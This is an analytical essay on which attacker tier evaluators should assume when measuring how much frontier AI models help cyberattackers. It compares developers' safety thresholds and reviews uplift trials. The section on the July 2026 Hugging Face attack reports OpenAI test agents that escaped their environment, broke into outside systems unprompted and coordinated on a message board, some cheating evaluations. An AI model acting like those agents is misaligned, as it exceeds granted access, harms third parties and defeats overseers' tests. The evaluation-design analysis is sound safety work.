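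Some of the policy versions in Zhang's survey are out of date. Zhang used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, although version 3.1 had replaced it four days before the survey's cut-off. The wording of the cyber threshold did not change. For Anthropic, Zhang used version 3.1, but version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. For Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, the table below uses the wording in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which lists its members' thresholds as of January 2026.

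| Developer and date of policy | Attacker the model might help | Gain that counts | Can a tester check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | "Moderately skilled", such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive cyber operations | "Material uplift" in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Partly; "material" has no figure |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | From low-skilled to well-resourced experts, depending on the level | Usually "meaningful uplift" | Poorly; neither the skill levels nor "meaningful" has a definition |
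| Magic, July 2024 | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing | A "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure | Partly, on a simulated target and at great expense |
| Meta, April 2026 | None | Attacks at significantly lower cost or in less time than without frontier AI | Largely; Meta publishes test scores and example tasks |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | None | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Not with hacking tests alone |
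| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | Removing bottlenecks to scale (High), or attacking well-defended systems without human help (Critical) | Partly; "many" and "hardened" have no definition |
| Anthropic, as of January 2026 | None | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks | Poorly; "significantly" has no figure |

### Attackers who might steal the model

Zhang's columns do not separate attackers who might use a model from attackers who might steal its weights. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions "well-resourced state actors" only when it explains how strongly a company should protect the weights of a model with dangerous cyber abilities. It mentions RAND's OC3 in the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where Google argues that the people a model would help most with such weapons are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights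 as an OC3 group. Both phrases concern weight theft, so an assessor who used either as the baseline for a cyber uplift test would recruit the wrong people.

Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for both kinds of model, which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND designed SL4 and SL5 to defend against state operations, so Google recommends less protection than RAND's scheme would require against the states Google mentions. Google argues that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

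### Thresholds that describe an attacker

Amazon's threshold is fairly close to a usable test. A model reaches it if it enables a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate the development and use of exploits for them. In the Defense Science Board's terms, someone at about Tier I or II would gain the Tier III ability to find new flaws. A tester could recruit computing students with some training in attack methods, give half of them the model, and count the unreported flaws each group finds.

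However, Amazon's description leaves out time, money and colleagues. A student with a free weekend might find no flaws even with the model, while one with six months and a paid assistant might find several without it. Testers have to set these conditions themselves, and two who set them differently could both claim to have followed Amazon's wording.

Microsoft's framework has four levels and names attackers in the top three. At Medium, the model partly automates small tasks for a low-skilled attacker, such as choosing phishing targets. At High, it gives meaningful uplift to a "low-to-medium skilled actor" who wants to carry out highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits. At Critical, it either gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities or enables a well-resourced expert to use new and effective strategies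 against well-defended targets.

Covering both ends of the skill range is useful because a model could help experts a great deal without helping beginners. But the boundary between High and Critical partly depends on whether the person who exploits serious flaws is "low-skilled" or "low-to-medium skilled", and Microsoft gives no examples of either for cyberattacks. Microsoft also wants testers to extrapolate from the resources they use to draw out a model's abilities to the resources real attackers have. This is sensible, but it requires specifying a budget for the attacker.

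Magic's description is the most complete of the seven because it gives the attacker's education, time and money. This attacker doesn't fit well into a single RAND tier. The undergraduate's skill is close to OC1 or OC2, but $1 million and three months are roughly what an OC3 syndicate has, without the syndicate's ten professionals. A faithful test would be expensive, because estimating a "substantial chance" takes repeated trials, and ten at full budget would cost $10 million in computing. As Zhang quotes it, the passage also sets an absolute result for the student using the model, with no comparison to what the same student could do without it.

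### Thresholds that describe a task or an outcome

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* distinguishes between high-skill and low-skill attackers in its biological scenarios but not in its cyber ones. One cyber scenario concerns flaws in popular software that "would take human expert teams one month or more" to find. This describes how hard the flaws are to find, not who the model would help. Meta doesn't give the team's size, so the measure is imprecise. At the $500,000 a year that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed for labour, a month's work costs about $83,000 for two experts and $417,000 for ten.

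Meta's thresholds are nevertheless the easiest of the seven to check. Testers begin with simple capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles that involve finding a hidden piece of text. They measure "pass@10", the chance that the model solves a challenge in at least one of ten attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk as high and withholds the planned deployment until testers have tried the model on more realistic tasks. The model would confirm the high rating if, for example, it broke into a simulated corporate network and completed the attack without setting off the standard alarms, or produced a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

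The 75% threshold is low. If each of the ten attempts has the same independent chance of success, a model that succeeds only 13% of the time will reach it, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75. A low threshold suits a screening test, which should miss as few dangerous models as possible. But the realistic network test also allows ten attempts, and a real intruder who fails once may alert the defenders and get no second attempt. Meta does not connect the ten attempts to any attacker's patience or resources.

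Google's threshold is much harder to test because expected harm depends on how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, and hacking tasks measure only part of this. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may be close to a dangerous level, based on test results, expert assessments and other information. It does not publish the scores. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, considers it an improvement overall but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

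Anthropic's January threshold also did not name an attacker, but its examples included extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. Such intrusions require skills used after gaining access, which tests of finding vulnerabilities do not measure. According to Anthropic, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that text in February 2026.

The thresholds also differ in the tools they assume an attacker has without the new model. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Meta's excludes frontier AI. Amazon's baseline is "other publicly available research or tools", which seems to include existing public AI models. Suppose a tester needs 20 days to find a flaw without AI, six with an existing public model and five with the new one. Google and Meta would count a saving of 15 days, but Amazon would count only one.

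Amazon's comparison is better for estimating what one more release adds. But each release becomes part of the next model's baseline, so ten models in a row could each save an attacker one day and none would seem to matter. Google uses both comparisons. It sets a model's danger level against a baseline without AI, but when it decides whether to release the model, it may consider whether other companies already offer something similar with weaker safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors in this way could weaken standards across the industry.

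### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold when it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-defended) targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations.

A model can also reach Critical in two ways. One is being able to find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The other is being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

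Neither the High nor the Critical definition uses attacker tiers. High is mainly about throughput, but it doesn't specify whose bottleneck the model has to remove, and a small criminal group has different bottlenecks from an intelligence service. Critical doesn't need a baseline attacker because the model does the skilled work itself. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* lists lower barriers to entry for "malicious actors" as a cyber risk, which suggests concern about weaker attackers, but it doesn't describe them.

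Automation-based thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* could miss a model that greatly helps people but still needs their supervision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, makes this objection to the High threshold and also calls its definition vague. A criminal crew that works five times faster with a model is more dangerous even if one of its members has to approve every step. The definition lists two ways to reach High, and both involve automation. Because the word "including" introduces them, OpenAI could answer that they are only examples and that the crew's model has also removed a bottleneck. A tester would then have to decide how large an improvement is enough.

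OpenAI did not name an attacker either in the evidence it published as its models approached the High level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI then tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as still preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model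 at the Critical cyber level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

Because the threshold named no attacker, OpenAI could act on a doubt about the model's abilities within days, whereas an uplift study would have required recruiting people and comparing their results. But the designation doesn't show who could use those abilities. If a successful attack required $50,000 of computing, an OC3 syndicate could afford it, but an OC2 professional with $10,000 could not. The definition of Critical doesn't mention cost, so a model could qualify whether or not the professional could afford the attack.

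These definitions may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

### The Forum's advice and "material uplift"

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report compares its member companies' thresholds and is based on discussions among those same companies. The Forum advises developers to state what tools, skills and resources an attack requires and to consider attackers from novices to advanced persistent threats. It recommends that each scenario specify the attacker, the flaws and techniques involved, the phases of the attack and the likely damage, and that developers then consider linking the scenarios to particular tests.

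The Forum also recommends checking whether a model removes bottlenecks. Testers would compare the model with other available resources on five kinds of work: planning attacks, discovering zero-days, developing complex malware, gaining further access inside a network, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. Unlike the Defense Science Board's classes, this list includes work done after an attacker has entered a network.

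Four of the Forum's six listed members name no attacker in their cyber thresholds. They may name attackers in unpublished threat models, and Meta says it withholds some details of its scenarios for security reasons. But outside testers can't use unpublished descriptions.

The Forum finds that frameworks generally do not discuss what highly skilled and well-resourced attackers might gain from AI, though Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. It suggests that these attackers may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms, but acknowledges that they could do great harm. The point about norms is not very reassuring, because Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for the NotPetya cyberattack.

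Most thresholds that do include uplift let the developer decide how much is required. The Forum notes that companies use "significant", "meaningful" and "material" without agreed definitions, which makes their decisions hard to compare. It calls for a consensus on "significant" but does not propose a figure, and its own description of help for low-skilled attackers relies on "meaningfully".

Amazon's wording allows two assessors to draw opposite conclusions from the same test result. If a model raises the share of students who complete an attack from 10% to 20%, one assessor could call the uplift material because the success rate doubled, while another could disagree because 80% of the students still failed.

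Stelling and colleagues found the same problem in most of the twelve frameworks they examined. They scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because terms such as "severe" were not defined in measurable ways. The scores reflect whether a company had written down a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. Several of the frameworks have changed since. The researchers accept that some discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, but they calculate that a company combining the best existing practices of its peers would score 54%.

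A measurable definition of material uplift would have to specify the attacker, the task, the tools available without the model and the size of the gain. For example, Amazon could call uplift material if access to the model raises the share of computing students who find an unreported, high-value flaw within a month from 5% to at least 25%, when students with and without access can all use existing public models. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but an outside tester could check whether a model reached it, and anyone who thought it too high could argue for a lower one.

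## Whether to measure uplift to one tier

Most developers' cyber thresholds don't specify an attacker, so an assessor who tests a model against a threshold usually has to decide whether to specify one, and which. The assessor has five main options. The first three are to measure uplift to the weakest attackers, to those in the middle, or to the strongest. The fourth is to test whether the model lifts attackers from one level to the next, for example whether a lone professional at RAND's OC2 can use it to run an operation that normally takes an OC3 syndicate. The fifth is to specify no attacker and test the model itself, either on the phases that are bottlenecks in many attacks or on whole attacks without human help.

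| Option | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier (OC1) | Attacks by people who could not attack before | Extra volume for criminal crews; help that only an expert can use |
| Middle (OC2 or OC3) | Professionals and crews reaching more victims | Beginners getting started; help with long, covert operations |
| Top (OC4 or OC5) | Larger or faster campaigns by states | Most of what weaker attackers gain |
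| Step between tiers (OC2 to OC3) | Attackers taking on harder targets than before | More attacks of a kind the attacker could already carry out |
| No tier | A model that can do a hard phase or a whole attack | Who gains, and how much |

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute that included both novices and people with technical backgrounds. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the 157 participants had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so the difference between the two groups may be due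 to chance.

Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. An assessor who gives amateurs a task far beyond their ability will find no uplift until a model can do nearly all of it. An assessor who counted only finished attacks would also have missed the novices' largest gains, which came on the first questions of each attack. AI seems to have helped there by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue.

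Murray and colleagues call the step between tiers "target uplift", meaning how far AI lets an attacker who used to pick small victims move on to larger and richer ones, which may have better defences. They found no simple equation for it, so they compared results for small and large targets at different levels of AI capability. Before running a test of this kind, evaluators need to define an OC3 operation and have evidence that OC2 attackers fail at it without the model. The test would also miss a syndicate that goes from ten OC3 operations a year to a hundred.

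An assessor can test bottlenecks instead of choosing a tier. Aguirre and colleagues recommend testing bottlenecks because a small gain there could quickly lead to more successful attacks. But a bottleneck always holds back some particular attacker, so an assessor who uses the list from Rodriguez and colleagues also assumes the attacker is the Google specialist their experts imagined. A test of full autonomy comes closer to assuming no attacker, since the model does the skilled work itself.

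### The case for naming a tier

The size of an uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose 60% of testers complete an attack with a model's help. The uplift is 55 percentage points if 5% of similar people could do it alone, but 10 if 50% could. A reader who doesn't know the baselines cannot compare the two figures.

Zhang defends a common scheme for describing attackers against the objection that it would force developers with different worries to test for the same thing. Zhang argues that developers can fear different attackers as long as they describe them in the same terms, so that readers can see where they disagree. This is a good argument for stating a baseline, but it doesn't help developers choose one.

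A vague baseline such as "moderately capable" is not much better than none, because it can describe actors who need different kinds of help. Zhang compares the five-person criminal group with a graduate microbiologist who works alone on a biological weapon. The microbiologist has the knowledge but needs help with planning, while the criminals lack knowledge of their targets. A test designed for one would measure the wrong kind of help for the other.

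### The case for each end of the scale

Weak attackers are numerous and have the most to learn. In Murray and colleagues' model, AI increased the number of attacks most in two lower-level scenarios, OC1 phishing and OC2 data breaches. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues found a similar pattern. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not statistically significant.

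There is also evidence against this view. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Hack The Box, the training company that organised it, found large productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker results for less-skilled ones. The uneven split suggests that the teams were not randomly assigned, so those that used agents may have differed in other ways. Still, beginners plausibly cannot tell when an agent has gone wrong. If so, a model could widen the gap between tiers, and a test on amateurs alone would be falsely reassuring.

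The case for measuring uplift to the top tiers is that their attacks can do the most damage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 paper on biological risks, argues that AI may improve states' capabilities less in relative terms because they are already strong, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, private data and advanced equipment. The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks, where AI would probably help states mainly by increasing their throughput.

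An invented example shows that a model can add about as many successful attacks by helping amateurs as by helping state teams. Suppose 10,000 amateurs each try one attack a year, and a model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 1%. That adds 90 successful attacks a year. Suppose also that ten state teams each run 100 operations a year, and the model raises their success rate from 50% to 60%. That adds 100. The amateurs' success rate has grown tenfold and the states' by only a fifth, but the states' additional attacks probably do much more harm.

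Uplift to the top tier is also the hardest to measure. Few people with the right experience can take part in tests, and states keep their unaided abilities secret, so the baseline is largely guesswork. According to Zhang, in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that makes release depend on ruling out uplift to states may never get a clear answer.

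The case for measuring uplift to mid-tier attackers is stronger than either side usually admits. A criminal crew already has servers, a way to collect payment and a reason to attack every week. If a model supplies the skills the crew lacks, little else prevents it from attacking more victims. An amateur with the same model may still not know how to collect a ransom.

### Attackers can buy or borrow what they lack

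An attacker's own skills and staff can be a poor guide to its baseline, because it can buy access to a victim's network, hire a programmer or get tools from a government sponsor. The baseline should therefore include whatever the attacker's budget could buy. If a crew can already buy access to a company for $2,000, and a model lets it break in for $200, the model gives it throughput uplift, because the crew could reach that victim before. An assessor who left purchased access out of the baseline would report this as a new capability.

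This works only if the attacker can find a willing and honest seller. Borrowed tools are harder to account for because sponsors usually keep them secret. An assessor who suspects sponsorship can run a second test with better tools and report how much the result changes.

### Strong attackers use simple methods

Testing the top tier separately can be useful even if intelligence services break in with stolen passwords and published exploits. The tier sets the attacker's resources and goals rather than the difficulty of the tasks, so easy tasks belong in the test if such an attacker would use them. The assessor can give a well-staffed team routine work and measure how many more operations it completes with AI than without it.

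In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic's threat researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. An espionage group they call GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 after compromising government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used open-source tools and 30 catalogued techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out long sequences of steps with little supervision. A list of advanced techniques would not have identified this group, but a test of how much work one operator can delegate might have.

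### Attackers may not adopt what works

A model can be good at a task that attackers have no reason to give it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that attackers' adoption of a tool depends on whether it cuts costs, lets them attack many more victims, needs little expertise and helps them avoid defences.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as an example. The FBI's complaint centre found no notable increase in phishing reports between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT, which can write fluent emails, appeared in late 2022. An industry group saw a steady rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. This suggests that attackers were short of cheap domains rather than well-written emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the researcher Cormac Herley, who argues that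 some scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case more convincing emails would work less well for them.

They then tested three models of the time on 100 requests of the kind an attacker might make. The models complied with at least 90% and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. The researchers nevertheless rated the risk as moderate, because this help saved little money, did not allow attacks on a much larger scale and still required technical knowledge.

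The phishing evidence is weaker than it looks because neither a rise in phishing nor a flat rate would prove whether attackers had adopted AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend confidently to AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that an assessment like theirs can miss important factors, and that a change in technology could suddenly make a neglected capability useful. They defend the approach as a way of setting priorities when nobody can study everything.

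The objection is a reason to choose the tier carefully, because each of the four incentives appeals to different attackers. Lower costs attract criminals who want profit, ease of use attracts amateurs, and a spy may pay extra to avoid detection. An assessor can't judge whether attackers would adopt a tool without knowing who the attackers are.

### Agents make the user's skill matter less

Tiers rank people partly by skill. If an AI agent can carry out an attack given a one-line instruction, it may not matter whether a novice or a professional wrote it.

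RAND's researchers found strong evidence for this when they reused the tasks from their trial. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with models available in April 2026. Participants in the original trial, who had eight hours and chatbots from 2025, almost never solved the harder tasks. The agent solved each task in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people intervened only minimally, when a process hung. No novices took part in the retest, and the targets were passive systems that nobody was defending, so the result applies more to unpatched machines than to a guarded network.

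Guru and colleagues found something similar in real misuse. An account's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of its risk score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. This evidence is only suggestive, because Claude graded skill from each account's prompts and tool use, and an expert who types short, lazy prompts might get a low grade.

But measuring an agent's uplift still requires a baseline. Suppose an agent completes an attack 90% of the time, whoever starts it. An amateur who would succeed 5% of the time alone gains 85 percentage points, while a professional who would succeed 60% of the time alone gains 30. The uplift depends on the user's skill because skill affects how often they would succeed without the agent.

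Once such an agent is public, it becomes part of every attacker's baseline, and assessors need harder tasks. Attackers still differ in money, infrastructure and purpose. GTG-1002's operators set the strategy and directed the final removal of data themselves. A novice with the same agent would need to know which victims were worth attacking and what to do with the data.

The objection does show that hacking skill alone is a poor basis for a tier. Guru and colleagues expect the ability to build software around a model to become the main difference between attackers, which is another reason to state AI skill separately.

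### The Hugging Face attack had no malicious user

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face does not fit any tier. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing the cyber abilities of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. From 8 July, agents running on these models used a previously unknown flaw in a shared service to leave their test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to solve their assigned tasks. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July.

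According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research found in a review that about 1,200 agents had also cooperated through an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

This attack doesn't fit RAND's scale well. Its 1,200 agents match OC5, which assumes 1,000 people, but it lasted less than a week, which is closest to OC1. The agents resembled insiders at OpenAI, because they started with access to its systems, but they were outsiders to Hugging Face. The Defense Science Board's definitions fit a little better, since finding and using an unknown flaw is a Tier III ability, but the Board had in mind people who steal data to sell.

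More fundamentally, uplift compares an attacker with and without AI, and here removing the AI leaves no attacker, so the objection succeeds for this kind of risk. An assessor has to test it separately, by giving the model a hard or impossible task in a well-contained environment and watching whether it attacks the barriers around it. This tests the model's behaviour as well as its skill. OpenAI found that an agent had already tried to compromise the shared service in May, two months before the attack, when its task depended on files it could not reach.

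Tiers become useful again when a person directs such a system. OpenAI warns that threat actors may adopt groups of autonomous agents. The assessor would then want to know who could pay for hundreds of agents, obtain a model without safeguards and choose a target worth the expense. An attack that began by accident is evidence of what a model can do, but not of which attackers could do the same on purpose.

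### Choosing a main tier and a check tier

None of the five options is best for every assessment, because the right attacker depends on what the developer is deciding. The assessor should first write down the decision that the result will inform, such as whether to publish a model's weights, which customers to admit or whether to relax a safeguard. The developer should also say in advance which result would change that decision, because there is little reason to run a test that could not change it.

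The next step is a shortlist of tiers, based on four questions:

- How many attackers are there at this level?
- How many of them want to do serious harm, and how badly?
- Which phases can they not complete, or not afford, without the model?
- How much damage could they do if they succeeded?

Rodriguez and colleagues used similar criteria to choose which types of attack to test: how common each type was, how severe, and how likely to benefit from AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda likewise recommend estimating adoption and impact before building an expensive test. Estimates on these criteria will be rough, so it is better to list them side by side than to multiply them into a single score, which would hide how much is guesswork.

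The table below does this for RAND's levels. The entries are illustrative judgements, and an assessor would revise them for a particular model.

| Level | Number | Intent | What they often lack | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Very many | Mixed, often weak | Most phases beyond ready-made tools | Small per attack, large in total |
| OC2 | Many | Mostly profit | New exploits, colleagues | Moderate |
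| OC3 syndicate | Fewer | Strong and steady, for profit | A large supply of zero-days | Large, such as ransomware in a hospital |
| OC4 and OC5 | Very few | Espionage, or sabotage in a conflict | Staff time more than skill | Greatest |

CSIS proposes that the US government coordinate tests comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also recommends separate results for each group of users. Testing every tier is the best choice for a government institute with several years and a large budget, but it would be hard for a developer that has to decide within weeks. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues had 157 participants and still produced few clear results. Dividing the same number among four tiers, with and without AI, would leave about 20 people in each group, and an 18-point difference would amount to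 three or four people.

Measuring uplift to two tiers, a main tier and a check tier, is a reasonable compromise. Most of the money and participants should go to the main tier, the one whose result is most likely to change the decision. The check should cover the tier about which a reassuring main result would be most misleading. If the main test measures whether weak attackers gain new abilities, the check might measure whether strong attackers can carry out more attacks. The check can be small, perhaps a few skilled testers and some expert estimates, as long as the assessor decides beforehand what finding would lead to a full test. Any model that can act as an agent also needs the separate test of what it does without a malicious user.

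### An open-weight release

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that writes exploits well but loses track of intrusions that last more than a day. The developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them.

OC1 is a sensible main tier because amateurs are the largest group, they lack the most, and publication would change their position more than anyone else's. A commercial model may refuse to help them. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. With an open-weight model, someone else can remove the refusals and share the result. The testers should therefore get a version without safeguards, in a package that a beginner can install, while the control group keeps the public models that amateurs already have.

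The check tier would be an OC3 syndicate, which could afford to retrain the model and run many copies. The assessor would measure how many more victims the syndicate could attack in a month with the model. If amateurs gained little but the syndicate could double its victims, the developer should not publish based on the main test alone.

This plan leaves out states because a leading intelligence service can probably build or steal a comparable model, so withholding the weights would deny it relatively little. This is less true of smaller states, and a developer worried about them could use OC4 as the check tier.

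A published model also stays in use while the tools around it improve. In a trial that ended in January 2026, nearly everyone failed tasks that were easy for the agents Sperisen and colleagues tested with models from that April. Better tools were not the only cause, because the models were also newer. A narrow pass is still weak grounds for a permanent decision, so the developer should require a wide margin.

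### A restricted release

Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public because of the model's cyber abilities and gave access only to selected organisations. Guru and colleagues describe the model as nearly as good as the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. For a release like this, the developer has to decide which organisations to admit and how closely to monitor them.

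Amateurs come off the shortlist because hardly any of them could get access to the model. An employee of an approved organisation might get it, and so might a syndicate that steals a customer's account or a state that steals the weights. OC3 is therefore a reasonable main tier, though the employee and the syndicate need different tests. For the syndicate, experienced testers could use the model for a few days through an ordinary customer account with all its monitoring switched on. The test would measure how much useful work they finish before the developer notices and closes the account.

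The check tier would be OC4. Monitoring and safeguards would be off during testing, because a state that had stolen the weights would run the model on its own computers. The testers would have more time and colleagues, and the assessor would look mainly for extra volume and better concealment. A bad result would be a reason to secure the weights better, since stricter customer vetting would not stop the theft.

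If the developer later offered the model to everyone, amateurs would return to the top of the shortlist. The assessor would then need a new main test, because a syndicate's results with a stolen account are poor evidence of what a beginner could do with a legitimate one.

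## Turning the chosen tier into test conditions

After choosing a tier, an assessor must turn its definition into instructions for the people running the test. RAND's OC2 definition gives the participant's skill, time and budget. It doesn't specify how many attempts that person gets, which AI tools the control group gets, whether the model can refuse, or whether anyone is monitoring the target network. Zhang suggests deriving such settings from the attacker's profile, attribute by attribute.

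### People, time and help

Participants should be about as skilled as the attacker they represent. Uplift will look small if they are skilled enough to finish the task without the model, or too weak to finish it even with the model. According to SecurityBrief UK (2026), teams with AI agents in Hack The Box's hacking competition completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall as teams without them. Among elite teams, the figure was up to 4.1 times. The organisers probably did not assign teams at random, but a test on average players could have missed most of the elite teams' gain.

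Testers also need to match the attacker's skill with AI. Zhang would limit an attacker with basic AI skills to prompts that try to talk the model out of its restrictions, while an expert would also get fine-tuning (further training of the model) and custom software built around the model. If testers use these expert methods when simulating an amateur, the results will reflect the testers' AI skill instead of the amateur's.

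The tier should also determine the time limit, but Zhang points out that participants may need time at the start to get used to an unfamiliar test environment. Real attackers have usually set up their own tools long before an attack, so a short test without a practice period can understate what both groups can do. If the test is too long, participants may no longer fit the tier, since an amateur with six months can take a course and gain skills beyond the amateur level.

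Attackers also don't need help with steps they can already do. Zhang addresses this by giving the model the results of those steps as hints. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model succeeds at the first 60% of the time and at each of the others 90% of the time. It would complete the whole attack about 39% of the time. If the attacker can do the first step alone, the model only has to complete the other four, which it would do about 66% of the time, so a test that starts from the beginning would understate the danger. A test that supplies the result of a step the attacker can't do would overstate it.

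### Computing, attempts and tools

The model's computing budget should reflect what the attacker could pay. Zhang worries most about tests with too small a budget, which underestimate what well-funded groups can do. Evaluators can also make the opposite error, by giving an amateur $50,000 of computing and reporting that amateurs can now carry out the attack.

The number of attempts to allow depends on where the attacker makes them. An attacker can try an exploit on their own copy of the software as often as time and money permit, so a limit of one attempt would be too strict. An assessor who accepts one success in ten attempts on the same live network assumes that the defenders never react to a failure. Ten attempts are realistic for a criminal who tries ten different companies and doesn't care which one they break into.

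Testers also need to reset the target after each attempt, or later attempts will look better than they should. When Sperisen and colleagues gave AI agents the tasks from RAND's human trial, one model saved time and money by using progress that another model had already made on the target.

Zhang asks assessors to justify how the test environment corresponds to the attacker's infrastructure. Both groups in a trial should have the same ordinary software and the AI models that are already public. Agent software that took the testers months to build may suit an OC4 test, but they should use it in an OC1 test only if someone has published it.

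### Safeguards and defences

Testing with safeguards on understates what an attacker would gain from downloaded or stolen weights, and testing with them off overstates what an attacker would gain from an ordinary customer account.

Even with safeguards on, the way a user makes requests affects the result. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, named after the slang term for attackers who run other people's programs, tested ten models on eight simple attack tasks. The models rarely refused when the user asked for one step at a time, although they recognised the danger in a separate evaluation. An assessor who tests safeguards with one blunt request will probably overestimate how well they work.

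The target's defences should match those of the victims that attackers in the chosen tier pick. An opportunistic professional who meets a well-guarded network can go elsewhere, so a single hardened target understates what OC2 attackers can do. An OC4 team usually wants one particular organisation, and a target with no defenders overstates how far the team would get. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost much more and that results depend on how good the defenders are. The assessor therefore has to specify the defenders' skill, hours and AI tools as carefully as the attacker's.

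### RAND's human uplift trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND's randomised trial to learn how AI affects attackers below expert level.

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues had 157 participants, who were novices and technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The tasks covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The trial also included three complete attacks. Participants had eight hours. Those with AI used chatbots running on models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

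| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completion rate on the easiest attack | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder attacks | Almost none, with or without AI | Almost none, with or without AI |

Most of these estimates were not statistically significant, in large part because the trial was small. If the two skill groups were the same size, each had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. For completion rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 39 is about 22 percentage points either way, so an 18-point gain could be due to chance. A trial would need about 120 people in each of the four groups, or 480 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a gain that size.

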